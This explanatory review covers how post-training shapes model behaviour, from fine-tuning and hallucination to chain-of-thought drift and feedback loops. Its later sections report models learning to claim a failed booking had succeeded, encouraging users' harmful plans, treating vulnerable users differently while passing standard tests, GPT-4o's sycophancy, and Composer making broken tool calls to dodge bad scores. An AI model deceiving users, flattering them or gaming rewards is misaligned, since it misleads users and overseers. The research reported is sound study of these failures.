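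This partly supports the selection view. Fine-tuning on known facts mainly helped the model use what it had learned in pretraining, while it learned new facts slowly and learning them did harm. Training on much larger sets of documents can implant chosen facts, but developers don't usually make assistants that way. The harm in this experiment also depended on training for far longer than the model needed. Developers can stop earlier, although Gekhman and colleagues point out that this is harder when a training set covers many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They tested only one model, with short answers and no other tasks mixed in. Even so, they report that the developers of Llama 3 took such findings into account and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

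### A habit of answering, or lost knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge does not support, which would explain why the errors spread to unrelated questions. They also cite Kang and others (2024), who found that when fine-tuned models are asked unfamiliar questions, their answers resemble the ones paired with unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained on confident claims in those examples therefore makes confident claims when a new question is unfamiliar.

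*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets the effect as forgetting, in which storing new facts damages the model's memory of old ones. One of the original results fits this interpretation well. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts, its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The model answered every question at both points, so a greater willingness to answer cannot explain the drop. It had either lost some of its knowledge or stopped using it.

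Brief further training on a few known facts might show whether a model has lost its knowledge or only stopped expressing it. If accuracy on other known facts recovered quickly, the knowledge must have survived. In ordinary use, a model may both forget some facts and fail to detect that it no longer knows them.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown and replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". This greatly reduced the errors. The table gives results after 50 passes, as shares of all test questions. The figures in the second row are calculated from the share of questions that this model answered (55.6%) and its accuracy on them (61.8%).

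| Training answers to unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct facts | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Training the model to abstain removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but the model also declined some questions it could have answered correctly. Accuracy on the questions it did answer no longer fell with longer training. This fits both explanations, because the new labels don't train the model to make unsupported claims or give it new facts to store.

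### Why guessing pays

The model that learned to decline questions got 34.4% of them right and the other got 38.8%, so it is worse by the usual standard of accuracy. Subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones would reverse the order, giving about 13 for the model that learned to decline and −22 for the other.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the survival of hallucinations after post-training to the way most tests are scored. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 365 unknown birthdays at random will gain about one point and make about 364 false statements, while a model that answers "I don't know" each time will score zero. Nine of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and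 colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know".

A test score changes a model's weights only if developers train on it, but it can still influence which training methods and model versions developers keep. The same arithmetic applies directly in RLVR when the checker gives one point for a correct final answer and zero for anything else. However, Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training with RLHF or DPO reduces some false claims, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

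Their proposed remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues want this scoring rule in the main tests of ability, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

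### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a benchmarking firm, measures guessing separately from knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools such as web search. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

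The rate therefore leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of declining, so "guess rate" is a clearer name. If two models each get 1,800 of the 3,000 questions right, one with a guess rate of 4% would give 48 wrong answers and one with a rate of 59% would give 708. A model that answered almost every question correctly but never declined would have a rate near 100%.

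| Model and setting | Guess rate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Command A+ | 14% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |

The firm also gives each model a net score, which rises with right answers and falls with wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and Opus about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus apparently had more factual knowledge but gave over three times as many wrong answers.

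Some of the incentives have begun to change. In the firm's overall index of model ability, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and a low guess rate for 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% guess rate, attempting one more question would raise its expected index score only if it had at least a 59% chance of being right. If the index counted only accuracy, any chance of being right would be enough.

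Differences in how often models guess are hard to explain by pretraining alone. The argument about facts seen once concerns how many facts a model lacks, but models that lack similar numbers of facts can guess at very different rates. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the successor's guess rate was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that the guess rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not necessarily mean that OpenAI's models got worse, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

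Declining does not take much knowledge, either. Before that change, an Artificial Analysis board listed the lowest guess rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model can reach a rate of zero by declining every question, so a low rate is impressive only alongside high accuracy. To achieve both, a model needs some internal sign of whether it can answer correctly, and later training has to connect that sign to declining.

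Companies may change the pretraining data, the model's size and its reasoning between versions, so comparisons of commercial models cannot isolate the effect of later training. Gekhman and colleagues' test of "I don't know" answers comes closer, because its two versions started from the same base model and differed only in the training answers to the unknown questions. Later training must therefore have caused the difference in how often they declined to answer.

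## How reasoning and vocabulary drift away from ordinary language

Further training can change a model's language as well as the claims it makes. The model may give familiar words unusual senses, mix languages or write passages people cannot follow. Researchers call this language drift. They worry about it most in the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, because RLVR usually scores only the answer and people read the working to check what the model is doing.

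### From invented codes to mixed languages

Networks can invent a code under RL without ever processing human text. Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) trained several simple networks together from scratch, rewarding them only for reaching goals, and the networks developed a language-like system for combining abstract symbols. Lazaridou and others (2020) trained small language models on referential games, in which a speaker must describe something well enough for a listener to pick it out. Some words changed meaning. If a speaker writes "cat" for every dog and the listener learns to choose the dog, both earn the full reward. The changes in meaning were in the weights, unlike the vocabularies that agents sometimes form within a single conversation.

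The networks in those experiments had to communicate, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes drift in a model that reasoned alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with RL directly from a base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining data. Its use of ordinary words also changed. "Wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early in training but became much more common after step 8,000.

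For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent during RL, whereas reasoning trained without it became steadily more mixed. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and programming scores fell slightly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites another small model in which a similar reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy. Keeping to one language may therefore do little harm to performance, but it does not guarantee readable reasoning, because a string of unrelated English words would earn the full language reward.

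Sullivan and Koller (2026) point out in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that mixing languages may not count as drift away from human language, since bilingual people do it all the time. They set out to define drift precisely and find out when RL causes it.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller measure drift with KL divergence. Let P be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write in reply to a prompt x, and let π be the model's distribution. Then

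drift(π) = average over prompts x of KL(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

The KL divergence is the average of log [P(text) / π(text)] over the texts that people would write, where P is the probability that people would write a text and π is the probability that the model would. It is large when the model has become very unlikely to write things people write. Nobody can calculate P, but the proofs only require that it is fixed and gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

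Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR permits unlimited drift. Their proof uses a model that answers each question by writing the reasoning people would be least likely to write, then giving the best answer. They mix this model with the starting model, so that the mixture behaves like one or the other at random. The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model. As the starting model's share shrinks towards zero, so does the probability of every ordinary line of reasoning, and the drift grows without limit.

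The proof counts any sequence of models as a training run if the expected reward never falls, even if no real algorithm would produce that sequence. It shows that rewarding only answers does not rule out drift. Sullivan and Koller agree that this does not mean such a reward causes drift, and they note that RL tends to converge on solutions close to the starting model, as Shenfeld and colleagues found.

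Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, can cause only a limited amount of drift. Suppose people write a certain solution 1% of the time, the solution makes up 0.1% of the training examples, and the model's average loss on the examples starts at 5 bits. If the loss never rises, this solution can contribute at most 5 bits to it. The solution would contribute 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 bits if the model's probability of writing it were 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the probability cannot fall below that. A similar limit applies to every text that people might write, so the total drift is finite.

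In practice, however, a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ is effectively zero, so the ceiling can be far too high to keep the text readable. Drift also depends on the examples, since supervised fine-tuning on gibberish will teach a model to write gibberish. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a supervised run may drift further than an RL run on the same task.

Their last theorem is the most worrying because it implies that any cap on drift also limits reward. To earn the highest possible reward, a model has to give the best answer every time. People sometimes give every other answer too, so this perfect model is infinitely far from human language by the definition above. Mixing a little of it into the best model within a cap raises the reward. Since the original model was already the best within the cap, the mixture must lie outside it. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept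 more and more drift to keep improving models with RLVR.

### Certainty counts as drift

The perfect model in that proof could write all its reasoning in plain English. Its drift is infinite only because it never gives a wrong answer. The table shows how much this matters by comparing four hypothetical models, assuming that 90% of the solutions people write to a problem end in the right answer. The plain-English models write the same solutions people do, but change how often they write the correct ones.

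| Model | Accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Writes exactly as people do | 90% | 0 bits |
| Writes as people do half the time, and otherwise writes gibberish followed by the right answer | 95% | 1 bit |
| Writes plain English and makes one mistake in a million | 99.9999% | 1.5 bits |
| Writes plain English and never makes a mistake | 100% | Infinite |

By this measure, the model that writes gibberish half the time is closer to human language than either of the more accurate plain-English models. This is because the KL divergence, taken in this direction, averages over what people write, so a model that writes normally half the time diverges by only 1 bit, however strange the rest of its output is.

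The reversed divergence, KL(π ‖ P), would average over what the model writes. The model that never makes a mistake would have a drift of log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, while the gibberish would add a great deal to the drift. A cap at that level would allow a perfect score on this problem, so the theorem about capped reward would no longer hold for every cap. Drift under RLVR could still be enormous, but not infinite, because Sullivan and Koller assume that texts have a limited length.

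Sullivan and Koller accept that all the drift in their last theorem could come from the answers, with the reasoning unchanged, but they argue that this is still language drift. If a model used typical human reasoning on a problem that people nearly always get wrong, and then gave the right answer, the reasoning would have taken on new meanings. But if one person in a million solves the problem, the model could instead learn to write that person's solution every time. Its reasoning would be very unusual for people in general, yet any reader who could follow the original solution could follow the model's.

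*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) counts reasoning as legible if a typical person can follow it without help, whatever its quality. By that definition, none of the three theorems shows that better performance requires less legible text. Requiring legible reasoning can't raise the highest reachable reward, but it might not lower it either. Experiments would have to measure how much it lowers the reward, if at all, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested their last theorem experimentally.

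### Thirty small training runs

One study tested whether reinforcement learning leads to more drift than supervised fine-tuning, and whether this happens mainly on tasks that are new to the model. The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Each model went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) five times and supervised fine-tuning five times, with different random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

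To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each fragment, without the question, and guessed what answer the original model would give. A guess counted as correct if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong. The last two columns of the table summarise the difference between the two methods' legibility scores over all ten points. A negative number means the reasoning was less legible after RL.

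| Model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The base models did not stop after answering a question, but went on to invent and answer new ones. Sullivan and Koller scored the last answer during training, but also checked whether the first was right, and the table's figures for accuracy before training combine the two. Qwen's last answer was right only 20% of the time before training, so about two-thirds of its improvement under RL came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller describe this as sharpening a skill the model already had. Llama and Gemma had to improve at the mathematics itself, and they were the only models whose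 reasoning became less legible under RL than after supervised fine-tuning.

This fits the idea that new tasks lead to drift, but the comparison covers only three models, which differ in many other ways. The task also wasn't entirely new to Llama, which solved 8% of the problems before training. Sullivan and Koller did not measure pass@k, so the experiment does not show that drift accompanies abilities outside the base model's effective support, such as those *ProRL* reported.

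The legibility test may also measure concision and familiarity rather than language. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate GSM8K's concise solutions, and the three readers may well have learned from similar ones. Llama's reasoning after RL was wordier and more repetitive, which could delay the useful calculations until after the cut-off. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 for a dog and gives a 30% discount. After RL, Llama called the $100 "the cost of the dog" before correctly concluding that the grooming cost $70. The model's use of the phrase had changed, but a person could still follow it.

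In a further test, models read the reasoning of other models from the same family that had the same kind of training. Llama and Gemma models trained with RL were worse at reading each other's reasoning than those trained on examples, even at similar accuracy, but RL-trained Qwen models were better at it. Separate RL runs may therefore drift in different directions. If that also happens in large models, a developer could not rely on one model to interpret another's reasoning just because both had the same training. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their small models never became as illegible as some of the largest ones, and that they used only one dataset.

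### Do illegible passages help the model?

Some large models have written much stranger reasoning. When the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it found fragments such as "Ear illusions" just before the model planned its final code. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports similar passages in several models. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing those passages considerably harmed performance, which suggests that the models were using text that people could not understand.

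The evidence from one of those models, DeepSeek-R1, now looks doubtful. nostalgebraist reran part of the study for *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, using the same code but a different company's servers. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text.

| Result | Original provider | Different provider |
|---|---|---|
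| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning that scored 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Fully correct answers | 37% | 41% |
| Incorrect answers | 40% | 29% |

The error rate fell from 78% to 48% on questions where the original reasoning had been especially illegible. Much of the gibberish probably arose because the original provider had set up the model badly, not because RL had taught the model to produce it. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper did not properly support some of its claims.

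Jose still thinks models get some use from illegible text. Such text could be better than no reasoning but worse than legible reasoning, and nostalgebraist's test compared it only with legible reasoning. Removing the illegible text is not a conclusive test either, because the model must then continue from text unlike anything it would normally write, and that alone could lower its score. A better test would replace each illegible passage with a clear one of the same length, written by the same model, and compare the results with those from the original passage and from meaningless filler.

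### A new code, an accident or a random walk

In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025) lists six possible reasons for strange reasoning. The most widely discussed is that the model has developed a more efficient language. OpenAI's o3 used "watchers" for the people who might read its reasoning, which is only slightly odd, but many such small changes could add up to a private code. If this explanation is right, 1a3orn expects that removing the new terms should hurt performance badly, and that word frequencies should follow a pattern common to human languages, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

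Other passages look nothing like a code. One model repeated "overshadow", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times in the middle of its reasoning. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* points out that an efficient language would hardly need so many repeats. 1a3orn suggests that RL might have reinforced such words by accident, because it rewards a whole answer, including the parts that didn't help make it correct.

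The formula that DeepSeek used shows how this could happen. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If an odd word appears in one right answer and three wrong ones, the total push on the word is zero. If it happens to appear in three right answers and one wrong one, the total is 4.6, even though the word did nothing to help. If the word has no connection with success, these pushes cancel out on average over many questions, and its frequency changes at random. If it tends to follow good reasoning, it will keep becoming more common. Meta's researchers reported something similar in a coding model, where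 gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in RL, but sometimes increased later after a few successful answers had contained it.

Meaningless filler can also become useful. A long stretch of it may help a stuck model by putting some distance between its failed attempts and its next idea. In one example from 1a3orn, a model repeated a few words many times, wrote that it was going insane and should step back, and then moved on to a decision. Alternatively, the extra tokens might give the network more steps in which to calculate, whatever the words are. If either explanation is right, removing the filler would hurt performance.

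There is less evidence for deliberate concealment. If o3 used strange words to hide its plans, it should use them more when its behaviour is being tested. But 1a3orn reports that "marinade" was about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning as in human text when the model was solving science problems, and about 6,900 times as common in tests of its alignment. The last possibility is that two learned habits conflict and produce nonsense, which should happen most often with unfamiliar combinations of tasks.

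These causes could operate at different stages of training, and a single passage can show signs of several. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's report that the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 sometimes wrote illegible reasoning during long RL tasks, with invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. The sample is apparently about a game of patience. "K♣→t2" probably means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and a list of cards followed by "FULL" seems to record that the spare spaces are taken. A card player might write similar notes. The sample also contains rows of skulls, the German curse "verdammt" and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH", which are harder to explain as compression. The model usually returned to more normal language just before it used a tool or replied to a person.

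### "Claudish" in ordinary replies

In 2026, users began to complain about the language of the replies too. They used the name "Claudish" for a style they associated with Anthropic's Claude models, especially in programming. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng, who built a translator that turns Claudish into plain English, describes it as very concise statements full of technical expressions such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". He found that many of the words already existed in various technical fields, and that the style is distinctive because of how, and how often, Claude combines them.

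So Claudish, like the creature metaphors in OpenAI's models, is an unusual preference for existing words, not a new language. The models learned these words in pretraining, and something later probably made them so common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models also describes their reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon.

It is less clear whether the style compresses information. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors* argues that it does, and compares phrases from Claude Fable 5 with longer translations. For instance, it translates "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" into a 14-word explanation of requests that users phrase as questions. But "tasks phrased as questions" is shorter than either. Sullivan and Koller give the example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which uses seven words to say that only owners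 can merge. Other phrases, such as "The run day speaks first", are short, but a reader who doesn't know the context cannot understand them. At least some of Claudish therefore seems to imitate the look of concise technical writing without saving the reader any effort.

A user on slhck.info (2026) suspects that RL is responsible, and compares the style to private reasoning leaking into the reply. Anthropic's tests provide some indirect support for a link with RL. During training on certain programming tasks, another version of the model often showed internal signs of expecting a grader. When researchers suppressed those signs, the model became less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, so the model had apparently developed these habits because the grader rewarded them.

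However, Anthropic did not measure Claudish vocabulary in these tests, and a phrase like "load-bearing" could have become common for a different reason. Counting such phrases in the output of model versions saved before, during and after RL would show when they became common. Repeating the RL stage with a grader that penalised unexplained jargon would then show whether the model could do without these phrases, and how much its performance would suffer.

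## How rewards, reused outputs and user feedback turn quirks into habits

Outsiders cannot tell when Claude models began to overuse "load-bearing", but OpenAI has published an investigation of a similar habit in its own models. Starting with GPT-5.1, those models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. As with Claudish, the pretraining corpus contained the words but not the habit of overusing them. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward intended for one optional personality.

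### How the goblins spread

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the check to include creature words. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this very alarming at the time.

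The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI traced most of them to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so its average response had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. An internet fashion alone would have spread the mentions more evenly.

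Playful instructions could explain part of this difference. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers with creature words.

OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. But during training, creature words also became more common without those instructions, and by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate doubled from 8% to 16% with the instructions, it might double from 0.1% to 0.2% without them. The smaller increase is easy to miss, but it affects the great majority of conversations.

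The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers often reuse a model's answers, tics included, as training examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its programming tool. The habit was now in the weights and no longer depended on the personality. OpenAI does not say how much of the habit spread directly during reinforcement learning and how much came from reused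 answers. It could have measured this by training two copies of the model, one of them on examples with the creature words filtered out.

### Why a small preference can grow

The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how a slight preference in the reward can become a strong habit. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as a mention of a goblin, the formula reduces to

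new odds = old odds × (average of exp(reward/β) with the trait / average of exp(reward/β) without it)

Both averages are over the starting model's answers, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that 1% of answers mention a creature, that these answers score 0.1 higher than the rest, and that β is 0.05. Training with this reward then multiplies the odds of a creature appearing by e², or about 7.4, which raises the share of answers with creatures to about 7%. If the developer trains the next model to imitate these answers and applies the same reward, the share rises to 36%, and after a third round to 80%. To make the habit shrink, the developer would have to filter out more than about 86% of the answers with creatures before reusing the rest.

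Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result and point out that the average reward can be a poor predictor of what training will amplify. Suppose answers without a trait all score 0, while 90% of answers with it score −1 and 10% score 3. The trait lowers the average score by 0.6. With a strong penalty (β = 10), training makes the trait slightly rarer. With a weak one (β = 1), the few high scores dominate the average of the exponentials, and training more than doubles the odds of the trait. A developer could therefore see a bad habit decline in a test run with a strong penalty, then grow when the penalty is weakened.

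### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user against the facts or good judgement. The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

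The update passed OpenAI's automated tests and did well in an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. Its A/B tests typically count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they could easily miss the same problems as the new reward.

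The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that bad behaviour could block a release even if users' ratings were good. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test of the thumbs ratings alone, so the evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem is stronger than the evidence that this one reward did.

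People's preference for agreement may also be weaker than the episode suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between model answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest when the user was right. But when users made false claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answers.

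Training may magnify even a weak preference, and developers now often use AI judges in place of human ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to suppress those values. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement; values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Putting a description of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

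### Training on approval

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users' approval is the main goal of training. The researchers had a safety-trained, 8-billion-parameter Llama model talk to simulated users, trained it on their positive and negative ratings, and repeated the process.

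In one test, the model had to book a flight with a tool that always failed. The users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use, and the model learned to encourage those plans. Before this training, it had behaved well in almost all of these situations. Small variations in its answers were enough to start the change, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

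The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of the simulated users would approve of harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though the model scored better on the standard tests. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach a model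 but not how common it is.

Later work with real users found milder habits. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in 1,000. They combined the reward for hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested it at two strengths on live traffic.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
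|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a chat. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user had typed gibberish. If saying goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would explain only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone. The goodbyes were therefore a side effect that barely raised the reward, like the goblins. Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes at the lower weight, so limiting a reward's influence can contain a habit without removing its cause.

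The programming company Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They also describe two bad habits the model learned. The company had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. The engineers ended this habit by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

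### When polite thanks become lessons

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed loops of this kind for up to a year. In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp calls each run a "life" and completed 127 of them.

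Before training, the model averaged about 13 out of 100. With a judge that knew the true result of each purchase, its average rose to 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts averaged 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In five lives of a year each, the model judged itself with the help of the user's comments, and it averaged 5 at the end.

Kongsilp then tried a separate judge, a small model that was given the user's request and reaction but not the result. One version scored politeness as approval. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. On the first night, three of the five lives with this judge learned from between one and three such failures. They scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

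Such small mistakes did so much damage because the model mainly had to learn to complete a purchase. Before training, it bought something in only 19% of the test tasks, while models trained on true results did so in 99%. Being thanked after a failure taught the model to finish without buying, and a model that never buys has no successes to learn from the next night.

Across 97 lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons in the first 14 days tended strongly to end with lower scores (the Spearman rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that they always did). As Kongsilp acknowledges, this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night is better evidence, since every life started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives whose judge read users' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of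 those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of the five lives with this judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, a tenth as many as the lives that learned from true results, but Kongsilp does not know whether that explains the decline.

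Users' reactions cannot reveal what the users themselves did not know, even to a judge that reads them perfectly. In a customer-service test by Kongsilp, customers could not see whether the model had changed their booking or order. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Kongsilp used only simulated users, and larger models may judge themselves better, but real customers often can't check the result either.

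### Loops that report steady gains

Other methods have improved models through use, at least over a few rounds. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games without telling them the rules. Each model wrote notes on what it had learned. The researchers then trained it to answer without the notes as a copy with the notes would, and it played again. Success rates rose over successive rounds, and by the third round one model's replies were about 30% shorter. The method uses no reward, but the games' text feedback showed whether a move hit a wall, fell into a hole or reached the goal. The models were therefore learning from true results, as in Kongsilp's most successful lives.

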